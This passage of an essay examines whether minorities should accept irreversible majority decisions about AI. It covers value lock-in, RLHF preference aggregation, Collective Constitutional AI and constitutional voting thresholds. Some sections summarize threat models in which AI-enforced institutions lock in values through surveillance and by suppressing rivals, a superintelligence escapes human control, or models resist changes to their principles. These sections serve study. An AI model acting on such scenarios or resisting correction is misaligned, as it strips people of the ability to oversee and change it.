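Supporters of the missiles thought West Germany needed them to deter a Soviet attack. If they were right, refusing the missiles could have led to war or the loss of political freedom, and neither is easy to undo. Zippelius used disputes over how to secure peace and freedom as his example of a case where people can no longer compromise and must decide. When both options risk irreversible harm, irreversibility alone does not determine which side should give way.

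Sometimes only one option is hard to undo. A country that decides against a nuclear power plant at Wyhl can still build one later, but a country that runs the plant keeps the waste even after closing it. Nobody built the Wyhl plant. The missiles did arrive, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy them and their Soviet counterparts. The decision to station them turned out to be reversible, though the nuclear war that the protesters feared would not have been. Likewise, for the 100 voters, deciding to build an AI system that they could still switch off would differ from deciding to build one that they could not, even if both carried some risk of disaster.

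#### Every law leaves permanent traces

Another reply starts from Sunstein's point that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense. If permanent effects, such as those of a bad curriculum on the children taught it, were enough to cancel the duty to obey, hardly any law would bind anyone.

Andrae addresses this by distinguishing repealing a rule from reversing its consequences, and by asking which options remain open afterwards. The consequences are strictly irreversible if some options disappear. They are irreversible in practice if a society would prefer to go back but is deterred by the cost. Berlin spent more than 100 million euros on removing the Palace of the Republic, the former East German parliament building, but Andrae still counts the decision to put up such a building as reversible, because the cost did not prevent its removal. A society also does not have to restore exactly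 what was there before, as long as it can get something equally good. Nuclear waste is his standard case of strict irreversibility, since people will have to store it safely for some ten thousand years whatever later voters decide about nuclear power.

On this account the curriculum is reversible, because the next majority can choose any curriculum it likes. The children's loss is still a reason to choose carefully, but not a reason to reject the vote. People will disagree about how hard a decision must be to undo before it counts as irreversible, but a choice of AI values that nobody can change once the system is running clearly qualifies.

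### Zwentendorf

Austria held a referendum of this type on 5 November 1978, on whether to allow a completed nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf to operate. About 50.5 percent voted against and 49.5 percent in favor, a difference of roughly 30,000 votes. Parliament banned the use of nuclear fission for power the following month, and the plant never produced any electricity.

The losing side accepted the result even though it was narrow, and kept trying to change it by legal means. In 1980, more than 400,000 people signed a petition to lift the ban, but Parliament kept it. This is what we would predict if losers accept defeat because they expect other chances.

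The losing side in Austria's referendum had a real chance of reversing the result later because the vote had gone against starting the nuclear plant. The decision wasted a great deal of money, but the building was still there and parliament could have repealed the ban. If some 30,000 voters had switched sides, the plant's opponents would have lost by about the same margin, and a few years of operation would have left radioactive waste that no later vote could remove. The calm after the referendum therefore does not show that people would accept an irreversible decision from a majority of 50.5 percent, because Austria's decision could be reversed.

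### Reasons that do not need a second chance

Without a second chance, the 40 lose the reasons that Przeworski and Miller gave, as well as the assurance that people can correct mistakes. Zippelius relies on this assurance when he describes democracy as a process of trial and error in which today's minority can become tomorrow's majority. He thinks minorities accept decisions more readily because they may go on criticizing them and working to change them. After the tenth vote, the 40 could still criticize the decision, but they could no longer change it.

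A fair procedure still gives losers a reason to accept a vote that cannot be reversed. If Waldron is right that taking part as an equal gives a decision some claim to respect, a permanent decision has that claim too, because its permanence does not make the vote less equal. Fairness is less reliable as a motive. Vobruba argues that a procedure makes results legitimate only as long as they do not cause severe dissatisfaction. Once they do, people begin to question the procedure itself. The Norwegian losers did something similar when they demanded larger majorities than the winners did.

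A vote that is fair to those who cast it also leaves out everyone who comes later. According to Andrae, majority rule holds over time only if a minority that becomes the majority can change earlier decisions. A permanent decision prevents this, so anyone who believes in equal votes has reason to object to it, even if she was on the winning side.

The other reason that survives is keeping the peace, and it becomes stronger as the stakes rise. It holds as long as a fight would be worse for the losers than the result. That may no longer be true when they stand to lose nearly everything, which is why Guggenberger and Offe wanted to keep decisions with such stakes out of majority votes. The argument also gives little protection to a weak minority. The 60 would have to offer the 40 something for the sake of peace if the 40 could seriously disrupt the life of the group, but not if an AI system made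 resistance hopeless.

Zippelius defends majority rule only within limits. He justifies it on the ground that each person's conscience counts as much as anyone else's, so a majority may not abolish human dignity or everyone's continuing right to take part in decisions as an equal. He also says that those who still reject the political system must be free to emigrate. A decision about a reactor or a missile can meet both conditions. But if a single AI system's fixed values settled most later questions, people's votes would decide very little, and if that system governed everywhere, they would have nowhere to emigrate.

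## Could a collective decision about AI be permanent?

The tenth vote is permanent only because the example assumes it is. Every empire so far has changed or fallen, and the values of an AI system might change too. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the fullest argument that such values might not change. They conclude that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years.

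One definition of lock-in is based on how much uncertainty remains about the long-run future. Before a lock-in, some feature of that future could turn out in many ways, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. By this definition, a bloc of 60 that was certain never to break up would also be a lock-in, even if the group could repeal any law every year. Human blocs do break up, though, if only because their members die.

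### How a lock-in would work

Suppose the 60 have voted for a constitution that the AI system will enforce. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. To fill them, Finnveden and colleagues would store a mind along with the text. This could be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the people whose values it was meant to apply.

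Digital information can also last. An institution can store several copies and regularly reset each bit to the value that most copies hold. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven about 4 times in ten billion. The copies have to be in different places, because an earthquake can wreck every copy in one building.

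The institution then has to act on the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. The AI systems would need only human-level ability and values close to the intended ones. They could also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban competing AI.

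Even a system that starts out loyal has to learn about the world, and its values might shift as it learns. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift. It could also give several such copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their answers. If the copies kept disagreeing on a question, the institution could pick a tolerable option and avoid the question from then on. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry.

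The last step is to prevent disruption. They assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or escaping into space to start again. It could assign an AI to watch every person, although they think much less surveillance would be enough.

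### What used to bring regimes down

History seems to count against all this, so *AGI and Lock-in* goes through the reasons why past governments did not last.

- **Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the war. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders.
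- **Aging and death.** Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not die. But Anders Sandberg estimated that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so death may matter less than it seems.
- **New technology.** Agriculture favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This kind of change would stop once people had invented everything important, or earlier if one coalition was too far ahead for any invention to let others catch up.
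- **Internal revolt.** Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If loyal AI systems did this work, a revolt would have to succeed without any help from inside.

Finnveden and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive, but it weakens the inference from "no regime has ever lasted" to "no regime could". It also matters to the 40, because a persistent minority that hopes to win one day is usually hoping for one of these changes, such as a new generation of voters or a split in the ruling bloc.

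### What the argument assumes

Their AGI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. That would be a kind of collective decision, but weighted by power rather than by population.

They claim only that lock-in is feasible, and leave open how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not change later. Perhaps most people would reach similar values if they thought for long enough, which would make early decisions matter less. They also don't think that lock-in must be bad. An institution could resist all change except through approved means, such as voting. The 100 voters could lock in a rule that they vote again every ten years, which would protect the 40 from the tenth decision but not from the other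 60 voters.

They consider the steps about storing values and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain about the step about acting on those values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could manage that by stagnating. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 percent or more.

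In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill considers how lock-in could happen without a single dominant power. A country could lock in its own constitution and survive among rivals if defense became much easier than attack. Two countries could sign a treaty that the military and police AIs on both sides would enforce, if each country could verify how the other had built its systems. Rulers could also design new beings, biological or digital, to approve of the regime. A dictatorship over such a population would need no surveillance, since nobody would want to rebel.

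MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could let a country bind itself irrevocably, for example to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would do it great harm. MacAskill personally estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

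### The skeptical case

Any set of values that people write down will be incomplete. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives this as a reason to fear lock-in, because the chosen values would outlast the moral understanding that produced them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed. Incompleteness makes a lock-in worse without making it less likely. A stored mind could fill the gaps, but its rulings on new cases would then bind all 100 people, even though none of them had voted on those cases.

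Drift is a more serious obstacle. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country might guarantee that its AI systems will never assist with some forbidden act. AI already helps build new AI, so each system would also have to refuse to help create a successor without the same guarantee. Steering one system reliably is difficult, and steering a line of successors would presumably be harder. A dominant institution could avoid the problem by keeping the same system forever. But it would then have to stop everyone else from building a better one, so its stability would depend on having no serious rivals.

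Rivals may well survive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for any one institution to pull far ahead. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so forever "just isn't at issue". This doesn't help the 40, because a lock-in of eighty years would outlast nearly everyone who voted, and it would need much weaker technology than one of a million years.

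Institutions also adapt slowly. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Few uses could be more safety-critical than letting AI uphold a constitution by force. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Interpreting a constitution in a new situation is an open-ended task.

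Slow adoption gives voters time before a lock-in, but it doesn't help them reverse it afterwards. An organization that takes twenty years to adopt a system may take as long to abandon it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. The skeptics give good reasons to doubt that lock-in will come quickly or last for geological ages, but they don't rule out that a decision about AI could outlast the people who made it.

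### Which decisions are hardest to undo?

Most actual decisions about AI are much smaller than the tenth vote. The test Andrae applied to nuclear power also applies to them: which options would remain open afterwards?

| Decision | Could later voters undo it? |
|---|---|
| A model's published principles | Yes, usually with the next model |
| A ban on building superintelligence | Yes, but not the cost of the delay |
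| Legal status for digital minds | Yes for basic protections, perhaps not for votes |
| Military or judicial power for AI | At first, then less and less |
| Release of a model's weights | No, though the effects may be small |
| Claims on resources in space | Probably not after settlement |
| Building superintelligence | Not if it escapes human control |

A developer can rewrite a model's published principles and train the next model on the new version. This would be harder if models did most of the training and resisted changes to their principles. For now, whoever hosts a model can also withdraw it. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

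Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy and pass it on. Withholding the weights leaves the option of releasing them later. But even an irreversible release changes little if other developers have already released equally capable models.

If parliament passes an ordinary law delegating military or judicial power to AI systems, the next parliament can repeal it, but repeal gets harder as people lose the skills to do the work themselves. An army of AI systems also replaces the soldiers who might have refused an unlawful order, and a government that no longer needs those soldiers may not allow the repeal.

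How easily a decision to give digital minds rights could be reversed depends on which rights they receive. Suppose the 100 voters give the vote to 150 digital minds. Repeal would then take 126 of 250 votes, and the humans have only 100. If the digital minds voted as a bloc, humans would become a persistent minority. A law against cruelty to digital minds would be much easier to repeal, since it gives them no votes. Refusing digital minds any status would also do permanent harm if people deleted or mistreated minds whose interests should have counted.

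Nobody has settled other star systems yet, so rules about them are still easy to change. MacAskill argues that whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely if they are easy to defend. Even resources within the solar system might be enough to give one country a lasting advantage. His essay *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of a billionfold increase in energy, which could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority without a war. That lead might come early. A November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* suggests that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

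Building superintelligence has the widest range of outcomes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues regard a misaligned superintelligence as an irreversible threat because it could permanently disempower humanity. An off switch would keep the decision to build one reversible as long as the switch worked, but whoever controlled it could also lock in their own values.

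The opposite decision, a ban, would be less permanent. Scher and colleagues propose a halt, led by the United States and China, until development can proceed safely, which might take decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and the parties could change both limits. Even a ban meant to last forever would need governments to enforce it every year. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo beneficial uses of AI. Some of those losses could be permanent, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have cured.

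### Lock-in without a vote

An outcome can become permanent without anyone choosing to make it so. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to become stable for a few centuries. It would not need to decide at the start which values to lock in, and there might be no clear moment when lock-in happened. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for a permanent lock-in.

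Such a process doesn't need a group that wants power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws on research into older technologies, where lock-in often came from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with other users, and sometimes from small chance events. Suppose the 100 voters let an AI system draft the budget, and later let it schedule court cases and assign police patrols. Each change saves money and seems easy to reverse. Ten years later, nobody remembers how to do the work and the other systems all depend on this one, so the arrangement is hard to reverse even though there was no tenth vote for the 40 to lose.

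Money can have a similar effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a feedback loop in which the owners of AI turn economic power into political power while other people's interests matter less and less to major decisions. Some people who build AI already seem to think the outcome is out of their hands. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent human disempowerment after superintelligence, and spoke as if someone else had already settled the matter. One conversation is thin evidence about a whole industry, but voters can hardly contest a decision if nobody admits to making it.

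Small risks also add up. Suppose a society takes twenty steps, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being permanent. The chance that at least one is permanent is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A special voting rule for decisions with at least a 10 percent chance of permanence would not apply to any of these steps.

### What voters can know in advance

The voters in the example know that the tenth decision is permanent. Real voters would have to estimate whether a decision is permanent, and people who have studied the question for years disagree. The two blocs would also have reasons to bias their estimates, since the 60 would like to treat the decision as ordinary and the 40 would like special protection, so it matters who decides which items get special treatment. Waiting does not settle the disagreement either, because the clearest proof that voters can reverse a decision is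 that they have done so, and if they try and fail, it is too late to avoid the decision.

A voter still has reason for concern if she isn't certain that a decision will be permanent. In the earlier arithmetic, defeat in an ordinary vote meant a loss of 1, and a defeated voter with even chances in later votes could still expect 4.5 from them. If today's decision has probability p of ending all later votes that matter, defeat also brings an expected loss of 4.5p. At p = 0.1 that is 0.45, almost half the loss from the defeat itself. When p is above about 22 percent, the expected loss from permanence is larger than the loss from the defeat.

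Voters can sometimes lower p through the terms of the decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, though an end date helps only if voters still have the power to enforce it. Some risk will remain, so a rule that treats irreversible decisions differently has to set a threshold for p. If the threshold is low, voters will often need more than an ordinary majority for decisions they could have reversed, but if it is high, a bare majority will sometimes pass a decision that turns out to be permanent.

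## Does training AI on human preferences outvote minorities?

The tenth vote is imaginary, but developers already combine many people's preferences into the behavior of a single AI system. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Like an election, this process has voters and a rule for counting their votes.

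### How comparisons become one score

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives every answer a score. They assume that the odds of someone preferring answer A to answer B equal e raised to the power of A's score minus B's. If 60 of the 100 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B, the odds are 1.5, so the fitted difference is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

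Developers then train the original model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for departing from the way it answered before. Suppose the untrained model gave A and B equally often. If p is the share of A after training and β is the weight of the penalty, training maximizes

0.405p − β[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

The bracket is zero when p is one half and grows as p moves away from one half. The maximum is where the odds of A, p/(1 − p), equal 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the weight β is 1, the odds stay at 1.5. If it is 0.1, they are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

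| Voters who prefer A | Share of A with weight 1 | Share of A with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% |

With a weight of 1, the model behaves as if it drew one voter's ballot at random for each answer. With a weight of 0.1, it comes close to majority rule and almost never gives the answer the 40 prefer. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a technical setting that the voters never see.

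The result also depends on how often the model gave each answer before preference training. If it had given B nine times in ten, training with a weight of 1 would raise A only to 14 percent, even though a majority prefers A. Such a starting point may seldom help real minorities, because training data often underrepresent their views, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*.

### What the pooled score leaves out

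A reward model takes the question and the answer as input, but not the identity of the person who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores therefore rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others.

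The majority's favorite always scores higher when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 percent against each rival, so its count, the average of the two, is 0.6. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so its count is 0.7. B wins even though 60 people like A best, so pooled training can favor a compromise when there is one.

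But the 60 can take the win back by falsely ranking B last, which lowers B's count to 0.4 and puts A ahead with 0.6. The 40 can respond with a false ranking of their own, and at least one bloc can always gain by changing its report. Paid annotators who never meet are unlikely to organize like this, but blocs that knew they were choosing the values of a powerful AI system might.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a similar problem in a different method. *Moral Machine* was an online project about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used its data, about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people. The system treats each person's values as an arrow whose direction shows how much weight they give to features such as age, then averages the arrows.

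Feffer and colleagues considered a majority and a minority, each united internally, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. Even if both groups report their preferences honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and it wins less often the more the groups disagree. By their formula, a minority of 40 percent wins about 37 percent of disputes if the two groups' arrows are at right angles, about a quarter if they are 150 degrees apart, and none if they point in opposite directions. If both groups can exaggerate, the majority wins every dispute whenever their reports reach an equilibrium, because it can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's report.

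Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If mentioning the grants makes 80 users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20 better off by 10 units each, the net gain is 120 units, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning them. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model would leave the grants out about a million times for each time it mentioned them.

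Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their method fits a range of scores to each answer, and a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on data in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The test's conflict was between two sets of instructions, so it shows that the method can detect disagreement, but not that it protects a minority of people.

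### Maximizing the worst-off group's score

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect on minorities more directly, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42 percent, which is worse than chance.

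One proposed method sorts annotators into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the AI to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. One test compared the trained models' answers with those of the model they started from. With ten times as much data from the majority as from the minority, ordinary training produced a model that won 55 percent of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45 percent judged by the minority's. The proposed method produced one that won 57.5 and 60 percent, so both groups did better.

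That was possible because the tastes were partly compatible. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. If the 60 want only A and the 40 want only B, the best the method can do for the worst-off group is to give each answer half the time. It would do the same for a group of one against 99. The method gives equal weight to groups instead of people, so its results depend heavily on who counts as a group.

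### A constitution written by the public

Developers can also write down principles and have an AI system use them to compare answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this Constitutional AI. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to let the public propose the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Software then used the votes to sort the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

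The researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. To pass, a statement therefore needed the agreement of at least 72 percent of each group. If 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller agreed with a statement, nearly 80 percent of all participants would support it. It would pass under simple majority rule, but here it would score only 0.475 and fail. The researchers chose the cutoff to get as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution had, not on the basis of democratic theory.

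Anthropic (2023) describes high consensus on most statements. The final document had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues think is because it declined to give an opinion more often. They did not directly measure whether it followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) points out.

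Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, criticizes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because the chosen principles would govern the model even for users who reject them. He notes that the two groups disagreed strongly on questions such as whether AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and that the majority won a number of divisive votes.

The criticism is partly mistaken, because winning a vote was not enough to get a statement into the constitution. The smaller group could keep out principles it clearly opposed. But the larger group could do the same, so views distinctive to the smaller group stayed out too. The rule protected only the groups the software had identified. A minority of nearly 15 percent, spread evenly across both groups, could not keep out a principle it did not agree with. Caputo is right that these people would have to live with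 the result if they used the model.

### Juries and steerable models

People may fall into far more than two opinion groups. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed descriptions by 1,500 people from 75 countries of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, relying on experts or including unpopular views. The figures suggest that many people would belong to a minority on something, but they don't show that majorities oppose these values, because the answers were short and people may support values they didn't mention.

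Researchers who want AI to represent such disagreement call their goal pluralistic alignment. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, summarizes three versions that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished. They would treat the 60 and the 40 differently:

- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of reasonable views, so everyone gets an answer that presents both A and B.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches the population, so everyone gets A 60 percent of the time.
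- **Steerable pluralism** lets users or operators adjust the model, so the 60 can get A and the 40 can get B.

Steering looks best for the 40, since nobody has to lose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people themselves often distinguish what AI should do by default from what it should do on request. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who trained models on data from particular Reddit communities and found that those communities preferred the results.

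But steering works only when one person's answer does not much affect anyone else. Each user can choose how blunt a chatbot is with them, but 100 people cannot each choose the single set of values that an AI system enforces on them all. Even for chatbots, somebody has to limit what users may choose, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people disagree about these limits. If the 60 set the limits, the 40 could lose on those instead.

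Freedman proposes a jury for cases where the system must choose one answer. She fits a small set of shared reward functions, then represents each person as a particular mixture of them. The AI drafts several answers to each question, the jurors' reward models rank them, and an explicit voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers would ask new people a few questions and fit only their mixtures, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the whole system. She cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

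She tried this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and found that both the makeup of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Freedman used instant runoff, Copeland's method, plurality and Borda count. In the three-answer example, given the true rankings of the 60 and the 40, the first three rules choose A and Borda count chooses B. A jury lets people see who lost and argue about the rule, but under most rules a solid bloc of 60 still wins every time.

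According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, developers had not applied pluralistic methods to widely available models as of June 2026. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize the common practice of removing examples on which annotators disagree, which discards minority judgments before training starts. They gave four current models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between groups or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the responses handled the problem well, and another 13.5 percent did so partly. The prompts were few and synthetic, so the result illustrates a weakness but does not show how common it is in ordinary use.

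### Do early values become entrenched?

Developers replace their models often, so a minority that loses in one round of training could win in the next. That makes preference training much less permanent than the tenth vote. Freedman worries that developers will put off updating a model's values if it costs too much. That is a reason to make updates cheaper, but it doesn't mean they are impossible.

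A subtler danger is that the model changes the people whose preferences train its successor. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study such feedback in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using equations and simulations in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way toward that estimate and a fraction w toward whatever values suit current conditions. Users also influence one another and change at random.

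Suppose we leave out those last two effects and conditions change by v at each step. The equations then imply that users eventually lag behind conditions by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence. If α and λ are both 0.1, the gap doubles to 0.2. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, with λ = 0.01, it grows to 1.1. If the assistant never updated, the gap would keep growing as conditions changed.

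This is weak evidence about real people, because the model assumes the influence that produces the lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI can change minds. Writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64 percent of the time when it had basic information about the person. In a third experiment, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These results support the half of the loop in which AI influences people, but the experiments didn't track people through several generations of an AI model. The third also shows AI weakening existing beliefs rather than entrenching them.

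The simulated assistants also hold each user to her own earlier values rather than the majority's. The risk to the 40 would come from a single model that everyone uses. If it gave A 98 percent of the time and this led some of the 40 to prefer A, the next round of comparisons might be 70 to 30. Refreshing Freedman's jury would not correct this, because the new jurors would sincerely report preferences that the model had helped form.

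## Which decisions about AI should need more than an ordinary vote?

If the 100 voters want a special procedure for the tenth decision, they need a way to tell it apart from the other nine. Many countries already separate constitutional politics, in which people set the rules for governing themselves, from ordinary politics, in which they use those rules to decide on taxes and roads. James Madison drew this distinction in the *Federalist* essays, which defended the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the people establish a constitution, which the government cannot alter, while the government can both make and change ordinary law.

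### Drawing the line

The philosopher John Rawls drew the line by subject. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he divided fundamental political questions into constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. *Constitution and constitutional essentials* (Reidy, 2014) explains that the essentials are people's basic rights and liberties and the general structure of government and the political process. Values that an AI system enforced on everyone would surely count as essentials. But Rawls's list does not depend on whether people can undo a decision. Reidy puts environmental protection outside the essentials, among the government's other important aims, although climate change is Sunstein's main example of irreversible harm.

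Rawls asks citizens to justify their votes on fundamental questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, but he too doesn't ask for a larger majority. If the 60 could defend the AI system's values only by appealing to their own religion, they would fail his standard even if they won 90 to 10.

Quong (2004), in *The Scope of Public Reason*, questions whether there are good grounds for limiting this demand to fundamental matters. The 60 also use force to collect a tax, so it is hard to see why they would owe the 40 acceptable reasons for the AI system's values but not for the tax. However, this limit is more necessary for a voting rule than for Rawls, because people can try to give good reasons for every law but cannot seek near-unanimity on all of them.

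In *The Storrs Lectures*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (1984) distinguishes two tracks of lawmaking by how people decide. In normal politics, factions use the institutions of government to pursue narrow interests. In constitutional politics, which is rare, people appeal to the common good and a mobilized mass of citizens approves the change through extraordinary institutions. Ackerman later wrote that before a movement can make law in the people's name, it must persuade an unusual number of citizens to take its proposal seriously, give its opponents a fair chance to organize, and win majority support repeatedly as the debate goes on.

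This track requires more time and attention than ordinary politics, but not necessarily a larger share of the vote. The founders of the United States even lowered the threshold. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, all thirteen state legislatures had to consent to any change, but the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 declared that conventions in nine states would be enough.

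Extra time can change the result. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes how Taiwan's digital ministry brought together 447 citizens, recruited by lottery, to discuss investment scams that used faked videos. Many of them initially wanted to make online platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. Their second opinion was not necessarily better, but a permanent decision on the first day would have committed them to a view that many of them soon gave up.

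Ackerman's distinction is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. If people drift into a lock-in through a series of convenient steps, there may never be a mass movement to mark the change as constitutional. Madison thought that Americans had put their factions aside during the Revolution because they were in danger, but the danger from AI might become obvious only when it was too late to vote.

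In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she votes on anything else. The more people have to agree, the less she expects to lose from decisions that go against her, and under unanimity she loses nothing. But agreement takes time and bargaining, and the amount needed rises steeply near unanimity, when every holdout can demand most of the gains in return for his consent. She chooses the rule that minimizes her expected losses and the burden of reaching agreement, taken together.

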